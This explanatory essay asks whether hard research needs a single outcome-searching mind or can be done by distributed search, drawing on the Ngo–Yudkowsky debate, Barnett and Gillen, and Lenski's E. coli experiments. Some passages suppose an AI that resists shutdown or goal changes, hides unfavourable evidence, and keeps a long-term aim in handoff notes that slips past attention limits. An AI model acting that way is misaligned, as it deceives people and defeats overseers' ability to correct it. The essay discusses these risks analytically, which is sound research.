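# Distributed Search and Internal Search: Who Solves Hard Problems, and Whether It Matters for AI Risk

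## What is the difference between searching inside one mind and searching across many?

Search is a general method of solving problems by generating candidate solutions and keeping those that score well on a test. A chess program does this inside one system when it examines possible moves and picks the most promising one. In natural selection, the search is spread across millions of organisms, none of which is looking for a better wing or eye. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and useful traits spread over many generations. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how far this distributed kind of search can replace search inside one mind.

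In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that an AI that can do hard tasks will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour will be well described as taking actions in order to achieve an outcome. Both wrote from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They call a task hard if it is outcome-oriented, novel and diverse, and has a large search space, in which only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeed. In an outcome-oriented task, such as their example of curing cancer, people can say what success would look like, but nobody can write down the steps in advance. A novel task demands things the AI did not learn in its initial training, and a diverse task takes a wide range of skills.

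Other writers think this way of talking credits the single mind with too much. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. He wrote in a summary of the essay, reproduced in the blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that human intelligence is largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". The forum post *Limits to Learning* similarly criticises psychologists and AI researchers for treating intelligence as a property of the individual.

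The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the complaint more specific in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021). He doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lines separated fairly recently. He attributes most of the gap in ability to a range of small adaptations, which natural selection favoured much more strongly once humans had an accumulating culture to learn from. He also expects AI systems to surpass humans at many types of scientific research well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind.

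Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He could not see what the word "individual" added to the argument. He thought it mattered little whether a computing system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as its outward behaviour is coherent and goal-directed. Barnett and Gillen's conclusion is also about behaviour, so it does not specify where in a system the searching happens. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from people using "search", "mind" and "agent" for different things.

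### One bridge, several kinds of search

Suppose a town needs a bridge, and the design requires ten decisions, such as the type of bridge, the material and the depth of the foundations, with four options for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible designs, most of which would fall down or cost too much. *Search* means generating some of these designs and keeping those that score well on a test, such as whether the bridge can carry a loaded cart at a price the town can afford.

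In *internal search*, a single agent predicts the results of candidates and chooses among them before acting. For example, an engineer at her desk considers a design, calculates the load on each beam, then discards the design and tries another. The town builds only the one she ends up with. Let *x* be a design, *m*(*x*) what her calculations predict will happen if the town builds it, and *u* the score she gives to a result. She works out *u*(*m*(*x*)) for many designs and picks the *x* with the highest score.

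*Outcome search* is a special case of internal search in which the candidates are actions, and the agent scores each action by the state of the world it expects to result. The engineer at her desk compares drawings only by whether the structure would stand and what it would cost. If she instead scored her options by how many people would be crossing the river in five years, a good drawing would still help, but so would a ferry, a campaign to win over the council, or quietly removing an unfavourable survey from the files. The test would not rule out removing the survey unless the score also counted honesty. This search is much more powerful and much harder to predict, because it covers everything the engineer could do.

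An agent can search in this way without carrying out what it finds. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that only produces plans becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a switch that routes its output to a motor, so it can hardly think very differently from an agent. Ngo had been more willing to treat the two as different kinds of system.

*Distributed search* spreads its trials over many agents, organisms or experiments, and no participant conducts the whole search. Suppose forty towns along a river each have masons who build bridges roughly as their teachers did, with small differences. Floods destroy some of the bridges, and masons copy the ones that survive. After a few centuries the river has good bridges, although nobody ever calculated a load. The test here is *u*(*w*(*x*)), where *w*(*x*) is what really happens to a bridge of design *x*.

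*Selection* is the step that keeps, copies or funds some candidates and drops others. On this river, selection consists of the floods and the masons' habit of copying what stands. A *proposer* is whatever generates the candidates, here the masons. It can be as simple as a slip of the pen in copying a drawing or a mutation in a gene, or it can be a scientist or a language model, the type of AI that produces text.

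An *outer loop* is a program or institution that tests the candidates proposers submit, selects among them and asks for more. A government ministry would be an outer loop if it invited bridge designs, loaded each finished bridge with stone, paid for copies of those that held and asked for further variations. The proposers may be simple, or they may do a lot of internal search themselves. An engineer might compare a thousand designs on paper before sending the ministry one, which the ministry would see as a single trial.

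### Where the search happens and how the test works

Writers on this subject often contrast a planning mind with natural selection, but the two differ in two ways. A planning mind is a single agent that tests candidates by predicting what they would do, while natural selection works through many agents and tests candidates by what happens to them. As the table shows, a search can differ from planning in one of these ways without differing in the other.

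| | The test uses predicted results | The test uses real results |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | A chess player thinking ahead | A lone tinkerer |
| **Many agents** | A planning committee | Natural selection |

The chess player and the engineer at her desk belong in the same cell. The tinkerer is a farmer who lays planks across a stream in different arrangements until one bears his weight. He is a single agent who is searching, but he does little internal search because he tests the arrangements on the stream rather than in his head. The committee consists of several engineers who each calculate part of the problem before they meet to choose a design. They predict, as the chess player does, but the predictions are spread across several minds. If the chair directs every step, the committee is closer to one agent with assistants, but if nobody oversees the whole, it is a distributed search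 made up of internal searches.

Predictions take little effort, but they go wrong wherever *m*(*x*) and *w*(*x*) differ. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 after a moderate wind set its deck twisting in a way that the designers had not allowed for. A real trial avoids this kind of error, but every failure destroys a bridge. If one design in a thousand is sound, a builder who picks designs at random should expect to build about a thousand bridges for each good one. Forty towns that work at the same time still need about a thousand bridges between them, because their proposals are no better than the single builder's. However, they finish in some 25 rounds of building instead of a thousand, and each town bears a fortieth of the loss.

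In board games, the difference between the two kinds of search nearly disappears. The rules are fully known, so a position that a player imagines correctly is as informative as one on the board. MIRI's reply to Chollet uses the example of Go. Human knowledge of the game had built up over generations, in records of old games and in the heads of masters, which makes it a fair example of distributed search. AlphaGo began by learning from a collection of such games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none and reached a level far above any human after three days of play against itself, surpassing what generations of players had found. How far this carries over to other fields is less clear, because a practice game of Go costs almost nothing and has an indisputable winner, while trials of bridges and medicines are expensive and their results can be disputed.

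Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet covers moving down the table from one row to the next. He says that the number of agents matters little when the whole is coherent. A committee that steadily works to get people across the river could be an outcome searcher as a whole even if no member has the full plan, so replacing one planner with fifty does not by itself remove the planning. A system without any planner also has to move from predicted results to real ones, which is a separate change.

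### Science and evolution as counterexamples

Science belongs in the bottom row of the table and spans both columns. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe breakthroughs such as the COVID-19 vaccines, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and the structure of DNA as distributed exploration. In each case, they write, researchers tried many approaches at once, and the one that succeeded was not obviously right at the outset. They conclude that deep advances from AI are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one.

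Their cases contain a lot of thinking ahead, though. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA were experimental results that limited what shape the molecule could have. James Watson and Francis Crick then worked out a structure that fit those limits, which is a clear case of internal search. Scientists choosing an experiment usually predict what it would show under each of two rival theories, and those applying for a grant plan even further ahead. The community selects among its members' proposals, but the members throw out most of their own ideas before anyone else hears of them.

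The history of science counts heavily against the claim that a hard new problem needs a single mind that holds the whole search. Barnett and Gillen's own examples of work on the scale they have in mind also count heavily against it. These include the Apollo Program, the Human Genome Project and the development of microbiology from the first sightings of microbes. Apollo had a central plan, but no one person could have worked out all of it, and microbiology had no central plan. The history of science does not refute the weaker claim that the process needs some minds that predict results and choose among them, because science has always had such minds.

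Evolution bears on both claims. Mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, and selection acts on what happens to the animal or plant that carries them. Yet this process produced eyes, wings and brains. If those count as solutions to hard new problems, such solutions do not always need a mind that looks ahead, and evolution is a stronger counterexample than science. But Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, while human engineers build skyscrapers and cars.

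Evolution is clearer evidence than science that foresight is unnecessary, but it would be strange to build a research project that relied on blind variation when capable proposers are available. A community of AIs doing research would look much more like science. Its members, like scientists, might do a great deal of internal search, so its success would tell us little about whether AI can succeed without it.

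The question matters for AI because if only a system that searches over outcomes can do the hardest research, then the most useful systems will also have a reason to resist interference. An AI that scores its actions by how many people end up across the river will predict a lower score if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so it will favor preventing that unless the score penalizes doing so. Barnett and Gillen expect such systems to be difficult to supervise and contain while they remain useful, and they think current training methods specify an AI's goals very imprecisely. A distributed search might avoid the problem if none of its parts pursued the overall result, although Yudkowsky's point about coherent groups gives some reason to doubt that dividing the work is enough.

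That leaves three questions. Can distributed search solve problems that are both hard and new with a feasible amount of resources? Can AI research systems use distributed search as nature and science do, or will the models inside them end up doing the searching themselves? If such a system can be built, is it any safer than a single mind with the same abilities?

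## Why might a hard new problem require one mind to search over outcomes?

Over two days in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing whether an AI could do groundbreaking research without also being dangerous. Ngo thought that an AI might become far better than people at science while staying fairly poor at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this do not see how much the two abilities have in common. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), he asks others not to call anything he said in the debate his "main argument", because he chose his answers to suit Ngo's questions.

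### Searching for the right input

Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind as searches for an input whose result scores highly. A result function, *r*, turns each input into a result, and a second function, *u*, scores that result. For the town that needs a bridge, the input is a design *x*, and the task is to make *u*(*r*(*x*)) high. Here *r* could be the engineer's prediction, *m*, or what really happens, *w*, so the description fits a planner and a row of masons equally well.

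Yudkowsky meant it to cover ordinary behaviour too. A person placed in two very different environments finds food in both, through different movements. He inferred that something inside the person is in effect searching for movements that lead to food.

Ngo first asked about AIs that prove mathematical theorems, and then about AIs that solve scientific problems. Yudkowsky thought science was a good deal riskier. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Science also involves forming hypotheses about the real world, so an AI that does science has to model that world. Most kinds of science need experiments, and Yudkowsky argued that designing one is itself a search. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether frost or heavy carts are cracking a bridge has to predict the consequences of different actions under each theory, then choose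 an action, such as closing one lane for the winter, that would turn out differently depending on which theory is true.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only interpreted data it hadn't helped produce would lack an important part of searching over outcomes. He thought it would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but less dangerous than an active scientist. Ngo suggested that reasoning about one's effects on the world comes in degrees, and that a good scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky thought the amount of this reasoning mattered less than the machinery behind it. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would be hardly easier than asking them for a hundred million.

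Ngo raised the possibility that a mind could follow rules instead of pursuing results. Yudkowsky argued that a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A manager who does not trust a bureaucrat with a goal works out in advance what the bureaucrat should do and writes it down. To work as well as an intelligent person pursuing the goal, the book would need a rule for every difference in circumstances that matters. If the right action depended on 30 yes-or-no observations, a complete book could run to 2³⁰ entries, or just over a billion. Many of them could be merged, but a person who understands the goal and can predict results does not need the book.

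Ngo agreed and said he had stated his original claim about rules too broadly. Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, added that people have a good reason to put up with rulebooks, since they are willing to give up some competence for rule-followers who are easier to understand and trust.

### Why an AI could not prepare every answer in advance

Barnett and Gillen argue more systematically for a similar conclusion. They begin by noting that hard tasks are outcome-oriented. If someone asks for a cake without giving a recipe, the cook has to work out how to make it. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer also leaves the method open, on a much larger scale. A successful cure could be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

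Researchers cannot foresee most of the obstacles to solving a hard new problem, which are often unlike anything that came before. A programmer may need to invent a data structure for one awkward problem. A scientist may have to sort through a dispute about which data are real before choosing the next experiment. Money, equipment and skills run short at different times. Barnett and Gillen argue that a new strategy is successful because it still leads to the desired outcome, and that good strategies become harder to describe in any other way as the obstacles become more varied.

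An AI could in principle work out its response to every obstacle beforehand, but this would take a huge amount of computation. Suppose there are *N* possible obstacles, each takes an amount *c* of computation to solve, and the project will meet *k* of them. Preparing for every obstacle takes *Nc*. Solving obstacles as they arise takes *kc*, plus the computation needed to develop a general method for solving them. If a project will meet a hundred obstacles out of a possible million, the second approach takes less computation unless developing the general method takes as much as solving 999,900 obstacles. Preparation also fails against a kind of obstacle that nobody thought of, while an AI that stores its target outcome can at least try to understand the new obstacle and find a way around it.

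Barnett and Gillen conclude that the AI must be able to recognise which actions lead to success and to calculate strategies as it goes. They call a goal consequentialist if the actions affect success only through the future state they bring about. If *G* is success, *s* is that future state and *a* is the actions, then

P(*G* | *s*, *a*) = P(*G* | *s*).

In words, an observer who knows how things turned out learns nothing more about whether the agent succeeded by finding out what it did. A rule such as "don't kill" is different because it concerns what the agent does on the way. Barnett and Gillen allow for an AI that has both goals about outcomes and rules about conduct, as a chess player aims for checkmate and follows the rules about legal moves. They also say that the AI need not pursue outcomes perfectly, or by any means necessary, but only well enough to finish hard tasks.

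They also claim that much of the work has to happen in sequence. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve cells carry electrical signals by putting electrodes inside squid nerve fibres. They could do this only because biologists already knew that some squid have extremely large fibres. Newton and Leibniz connected integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but Riemann could not define integration rigorously in the 19th until others had developed the theory of limits.

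Barnett and Gillen expect the AI to direct its own learning, because a project like this keeps requiring facts and skills that nobody had at the start. A human supervisor could decide what it should learn next, but she would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, so the research would go little faster than human research. If she approved whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would still be directing its own learning.

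### Most of the work comes before the test

Where a hypothesis comes from matters in practice, because some questions have so many possible answers that picking them at random would take longer than anyone could wait. Scientists often say that the source doesn't matter as long as the hypothesis passes the test. In the essay *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky imagines a robot that produces hypotheses by working a Ouija board using the digits of pi. If experiments kept confirming them, nothing in the official method of science would count against the robot, but in practice the Ouija board would be useless for such questions.

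Yudkowsky's example is a search among the roughly 4 billion equations that 32 bits can specify. Raising the right one to a probability of 10% takes about 29 bits of evidence, while raising it from 10% to 90% takes only about six more, where each bit doubles the odds. A scientist who thinks of the right equation and considers it worth testing must already have most of the evidence needed to identify it, even if she does not know it yet. The experiment then shows her and everyone else that the equation is right. Yudkowsky says that this applies more to original science than to routine science, where there may be only a few obvious answers.

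In the essay, Yudkowsky also complains that scientific communities change their minds slowly. Prejudice and herd behaviour push scientists towards beliefs that the evidence does not support, and it takes extra evidence to push them back. He quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Even so, he says that science reaches the truth eventually, and that this has been enough to produce a technological civilisation. His complaint is therefore weaker than a claim that the community cannot solve the problem.

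When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to scientific reasoning later in 2021, Ngo offered two pictures of discovery. In the first, scientists deliberately pursue hypotheses and ways to test them. In the second, they depend on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's effects in the world. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second was false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in sensible places, guided by intuition that earlier successes and failures had trained. Similarly, an adult walks without planning each step, but she learned to walk as a baby by falling over.

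Ngo thought the first picture probably fit human scientists, though perhaps only because evolution has adapted people so little to science. It has adapted them much more to sport, where a coach can tell a player what to practise and the player then relies almost entirely on trained intuition. Yudkowsky's example of walking is compatible with this, because an adult who searched for how to walk as a baby may now do very little searching. If scientific intuition works in the same way, some of the search behind a discovery happened long before the discovery.

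### From "something searches" to "one mind searches"

If these arguments are right, hard new problems require a lot of search, and much of it has to respond to obstacles as they come up. The claim that one mind has to do all of this search needs a further argument.

Barnett and Gillen define consequentialism by behaviour. They do not describe how their AI works inside, and they expect its workings to be a mess, as they are in humans. An institution could therefore fit their definition. When tumours become resistant to a drug, some laboratories study how the resistance arises and others try combining the drug with a second one, while funders move money towards whatever looks promising. The field keeps moving towards a cure although nobody directs all of it. Barnett and Gillen use the decades of work by thousands of people on cancer to estimate the minimum size of the task. That work has not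 produced a general cure, but it shows that a group can keep adapting to new obstacles without a single planner.

Soares took a similar view in his summary of the 2021 debate, saying that the consequentialism was in the plan rather than in the thinking behind it. A plan that reliably produces a particular outcome needs ways of getting back on course, and he used "plan" broadly enough to include a group of humans and an AI who keep revising what they do together. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth says it is a mistake to think the problem lies in the AI making the decisions and not in the difficulty of the search.

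Yudkowsky's own example of a cat is hard to reconcile with a requirement for a single planner. A cat catches mice in many circumstances, but as far as he knew it does not imagine plans the way people do. He said evolution built the cat to learn, and each failure to catch a mouse adjusts small parts of its brain. Those parts later work towards the same end because of their shared history. He warned Ngo that somebody could inspect every neuron, find no goal pursuit in any of them and wrongly conclude that the cat had none. The warning also applies to research institutions. But if pursuit of a goal can be spread over neurons and past generations, it can presumably be spread over scientists.

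Serial work does not require a single mind either. Riemann was born 99 years after Newton died, and the zoologist J. Z. Young drew physiologists' attention to the squid's giant nerve fibres in the 1930s. In both cases, several people contributed to the chain of discoveries and left their results where others could find them. A single mind would save the time they spent writing and reading, which could be a large advantage on a long chain.

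Coordination is another reason to favour one mind. Yudkowsky said that an agent that handles hard problems has to stop working against itself. An agent that buys something with five apples on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday and later trades each orange for one apple ends up with two apples instead of five. An institution can easily make this kind of mistake if different departments make the trades without talking to each other. However, Yudkowsky also gave an example of steps that fit together without a supervisor. In a long piece of arithmetic, each step follows a local rule, and the conclusion is true even though nothing in the person's head checks every step against all the numbers. Several mathematicians can divide up a proof for the same reason.

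The argument about self-directed learning comes closer to showing that one agent must do the search, since the person working on a problem often knows best what knowledge is missing. But Barnett and Gillen use it to argue against having a human supervisor direct the learning of an AI that understands more than the supervisor does. A group of specialists who told one another what they needed would not be limited by a supervisor's understanding.

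*Faster Than Science* gives the best reason to think that some mind must search before the test. But Yudkowsky refers to "individual scientists (or working groups)", and earlier researchers can do much of the work of narrowing down the hypotheses, as Franklin did for Watson and Crick. The scientist in the essay is also looking for a hypothesis that fits the evidence, so her search is internal but is not an outcome search. Designing an experiment is closer to outcome search, though the experimenter may only want a clear reading on an instrument, and she can do her job without choosing her actions by whether they will cure cancer.

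The case for a single mind rests mainly on assumptions about how people will build AI. Barnett and Gillen assume from the start that developers have trained an AI that can do the whole task. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and Yudkowsky thinks training will usually find patterns that help with many of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He compares this to training an AI to drive red cars, which will also make it able to drive blue ones. He also told Ngo that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers might be able to run more and more of an AI. People may form research communities partly to cope with a limitation that AIs do not share.

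These are reasons to expect that a single mind would need fewer resources, or that developers would build one first, but they don't show that a single mind is necessary. Yudkowsky made this distinction when Ngo paraphrased him as saying what an AI "will need" to do. He replied that very little is necessary across all possible designs. Someone could accept nearly all of his argument and still think that a group could do the same work with more resources.

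It would then matter what the group's members were like. A comment on *shah and yudkowsky on alignment plans* quotes Yudkowsky asking whether a system has "a little goal-oriented mind inside there" that solves science problems as humans do. The same question applies to every member of a research institution and to the institution as a whole.

### Shallow thoughts and short memories

Yudkowsky conceded that some hard problems might not need a deep mind. For example, a program might prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would make up for this by memorising an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns from practice against itself and by searching deeply. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

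The program would probably need an outer framework to tell it where to search, like that of AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a separate procedure that explores what might follow from them. Yudkowsky conceded that such a framework could be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. The part that proposes steps would then be separate from the procedure that guides it, but the system would still have to look ahead. Theorems are also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof without doing anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not think his concession applied to AI safety research.

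Yudkowsky had said that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned masses of shallow patterns. Ngo suggested that an AI might have a similarly shallow understanding of how to affect the world. Yudkowsky proposed testing this by giving the AI an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. Ngo then described an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the results, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember things for that long.

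Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was one sensible precaution, but he did not trust the limit to hold. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and could then process passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase and said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

Forgetful agents of this kind might suit a distributed search well. Each could work on a problem for two days and pass its notes to the next, so the project could last for years. But Yudkowsky pointed out that limits on attention can fail if anything the agent sees carries information about earlier events, as these notes would. The notes could preserve a long-term aim that no agent would remember on its own.

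Ngo also questioned whether AIs need to resemble human scientists so closely. Human genes pass on very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn it again. Ngo thought, and Yudkowsky agreed, that this had made individual humans better at novel tasks and more inclined to pursue goals. AI training does not have to impose the same bottleneck, and Ngo took this as a reason to think that AIs could know a great deal while being less driven than people.

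In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much shallow work can achieve. Yudkowsky thought that science involves some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it fails unless all are available. His example was academic "publication factories", which in his opinion produce huge numbers of plausible papers and little real progress. Ngo replied that people could improve spears and ploughs just by tinkering, though they would never discover relativity that way. He added that early engines did not depend much on deep principles.

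Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat, but tinkerers had built a working engine before then. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, about half a century before Joseph Black measured the heat that water absorbs when it boils. Deep steps were still important to the technology, because later engineers used measurements and theory to make engines far more efficient.

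Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways of combining narrow AIs. He suggested that if one AI lacked simulations to learn from, its developers could train another to help supply them. Yudkowsky objected that the second AI would need examples too. If real tests are too expensive to provide enough examples, adding another AI does not solve the problem. This is a serious difficulty for any group of narrow AIs that relies on its own members for training data.

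He thought it very unlikely, but could not absolutely rule out, that an AI could be a skilful scientist by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". If an AI did start to produce correct science papers this way, he would want to know whether its shallow patterns had added up to something deep.

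## How does natural selection solve problems without foresight, and at what price?

Natural selection produces working designs without any thinking. In the terms used for the bridge, mutation is the proposer, each organism is a trial, and its score, *w*(*x*), is the number of descendants it actually leaves. Variants that score well become more common because offspring inherit them. The process has no *m*(*x*), because nothing in it predicts how a variant will do.

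In 2007, Yudkowsky used the example of a squirrel to contrast natural selection with reasoning. A male squirrel that eats a nut may father more young months later, because he turns some of it into fat, burns the fat through the winter, survives and finds a mate. No squirrel can think this chain through. Squirrels like nuts because ancestors that ate such food left more young, so the whole chain had to happen many times before it could shape a squirrel's appetite. A biologist can see the connection between eating and reproduction by imagining the chain.

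Learning from rewards lies between the two. An animal can learn within minutes which action brings food, but it still has to wait for the food to arrive. It could hardly learn to eat well by counting its offspring, because the count comes too late. Yudkowsky also described a 1970 experiment in which chimpanzees chose between two keys. Each key opened the first in a series of five transparent boxes, each box held the key to the next, and only one series ended in food. To choose correctly, a chimpanzee had to trace the series back from the food before opening anything, which is a small internal search that natural selection cannot do.

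### One winter in a meadow

The *discrete replicator equation* describes how selection changes a population from one generation to the next. Let *xᵢ* be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, *fᵢ* the fitness of that type, and *f̄* the average fitness of the whole population. The type's share in the next generation is

*xᵢ′* = *xᵢ fᵢ* / *f̄*, where *f̄* = Σ *xⱼ fⱼ*.

A type that does better than average therefore becomes more common, and one that does worse becomes rarer. Suppose a meadow holds plants with thin, medium and thick leaves, in shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Thicker leaves help a plant survive frost, so the three types survive the first winter at rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The survivors reseed the meadow equally well, and their seedlings resemble them. The average survival rate is 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.422, and dividing each term in the sum by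 0.422 gives that type's new share.

| Leaves | Share at the start | Chance of surviving a winter | Share after one winter | Share after ten winters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 90% | 40% | 85.3% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 9% | 60% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Thick | 1% | 80% | 1.9% | 62.7% |

The same numbers describe a gambler revising her beliefs about a coin. She starts with a 90% probability that its chance of landing heads is 40%, a 9% probability that it is 60%, and a 1% probability that it is 80%. She tosses the coin once and sees heads. To update her beliefs, she uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. She multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of heads under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. Her new probabilities are 85.3%, 12.8% and 1.9%. After ten heads in a row, they would match the last column.

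Marc Harper set out this match term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). A type's share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the likelihood, and the average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. He also pointed out that Bayes' rule is narrower than the replicator equation, which allows a type's fitness to depend on how common other types are. A plant's fitness may depend on what grows around it, for instance if beetles gather wherever thick leaves are common, but a coin's chance of landing heads does not depend on how likely anyone thinks it is that a different coin was tossed. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) repeats a related warning from the statistician Cosma Shalizi that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but many processes with that form are not inference.

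The analogy with Bayes' rule also leaves out where variants come from. A waxy leaf might survive every winter, but if no plant in the meadow has one, its share is zero, and zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero. Selection only changes the shares of existing variants, just as the gambler can never come to believe in a kind of coin she has not considered. Yudkowsky's point that most of the work in original science comes before the test applies here too, since the analogy covers only the test.

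Mutation supplies the new variants, and a fuller version of the equation includes it. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), by Akyıldız, treats mutation not as a Bayesian update but as a prediction of how a hidden state will drift before the next observation. In the meadow, mutation shifts the shares at random between winters, and selection acts on the new shares at the next frost. The equation also assumes an infinite population. In a meadow of a hundred plants, the thick-leaved type would be a single plant with a one-in-five chance of dying in the first winter, and if it died, the best design would be lost.

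The same arithmetic describes the gambler and the meadow, but the gambler only tosses a coin, while 58% of the meadow's plants die in the first winter alone.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can watch this process in microbes, which breed fast enough for thousands of generations to fit into a few years. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that each day the laboratory moved 1% of every population into fresh liquid, where it grew a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, the researchers froze a sample that they could later revive. The bacteria could not exchange genes, so any new trait had to arise by mutation within its own line.

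The liquid in every flask contained a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, the compound that makes lemons sour. Bernard Davis had added citrate to the recipe in the 1940s for an unrelated procedure, to make penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently, and later laboratories kept it. The bacteria could not eat this large supply of food because *E. coli* has no working way to bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present.

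For years the populations changed in much the same ways. All twelve grew faster on glucose, produced larger cells and lost the ability to use the sugar ribose. Then, in January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Earlier cloudy flasks had all been contaminated, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too. This time the researchers tested the bacteria and found they were growing on citrate. DNA sequencing later showed that they carried mutations found only in that population.

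The first weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. By then the twelve flasks had produced about 28 trillion cells, assuming the population in each flask grew to about 500 million cells every day.

The trait may have taken so long to appear because it needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because it needed other mutations first. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different dates and letting them evolve again. If only a rare mutation was missing, old and recent bacteria should have been equally likely to evolve the trait.

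Clones from later generations were more likely to evolve citrate use. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The replays used 270 clones and produced 17 citrate-using mutants, which came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The trait was extremely rare even among the descendants of these later clones, but some earlier change in the population had made it more likely to evolve.

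Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) worked out much of the genetics in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. They sequenced 29 clones and found the decisive mutation in all nine citrate users and in none of the others. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error had duplicated 2,933 DNA letters, which put one copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that works in the presence of oxygen.

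The new arrangement barely helped at first. Blount and colleagues built it into a clone that had the earlier preparation but could not yet use citrate. After the glucose ran out, the altered bacteria took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, compared with the 24 hours between transfers in Lenski's flasks, and then grew poorly. Even so, they had a competitive advantage of about 1% over their parent. Later bacteria carried more copies of the arrangement, as many as nine in one clone, and the group showed that extra copies were enough to turn weak growth into strong growth.

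The preparation itself was harder to identify. When the researchers gave the original strain many copies of the arrangement, it grew only poorly on citrate, so some earlier mutations must have made the new gene activity more useful. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes later evidence of what those mutations did. Some bacteria had adapted to eat acetate, a waste product from other cells. This appears to have altered their metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Mutations with large benefits had also become rarer in the flask, so a weak citrate user had a better chance of surviving the competition. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years the trait had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

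### The same trait in a few weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich thought that the long wait came mostly from the way Lenski ran his flasks. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they gave bacteria citrate as their only food, or added just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. They transferred the cultures with added food weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and later improvements took fewer than 100. Bacteria without *citT* never evolved the trait, and the sequenced mutants had the same kind of rearrangements as Lenski's.

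Lenski's ancestral strain also produced citrate users by day 63, though only weak ones. Van Hofwegen and colleagues explained why the strain had done so badly in the original experiment. A cell with extra copies of *citT* benefited only in the hours after the glucose ran out and before the next transfer. Back in fresh glucose, the extra copies slowed it down, and each transfer discarded 99% of the cells. The strain also has a defect in the system that switches on a second transporter. That transporter recovers succinate, a useful compound that the cell exports each time it imports citrate.

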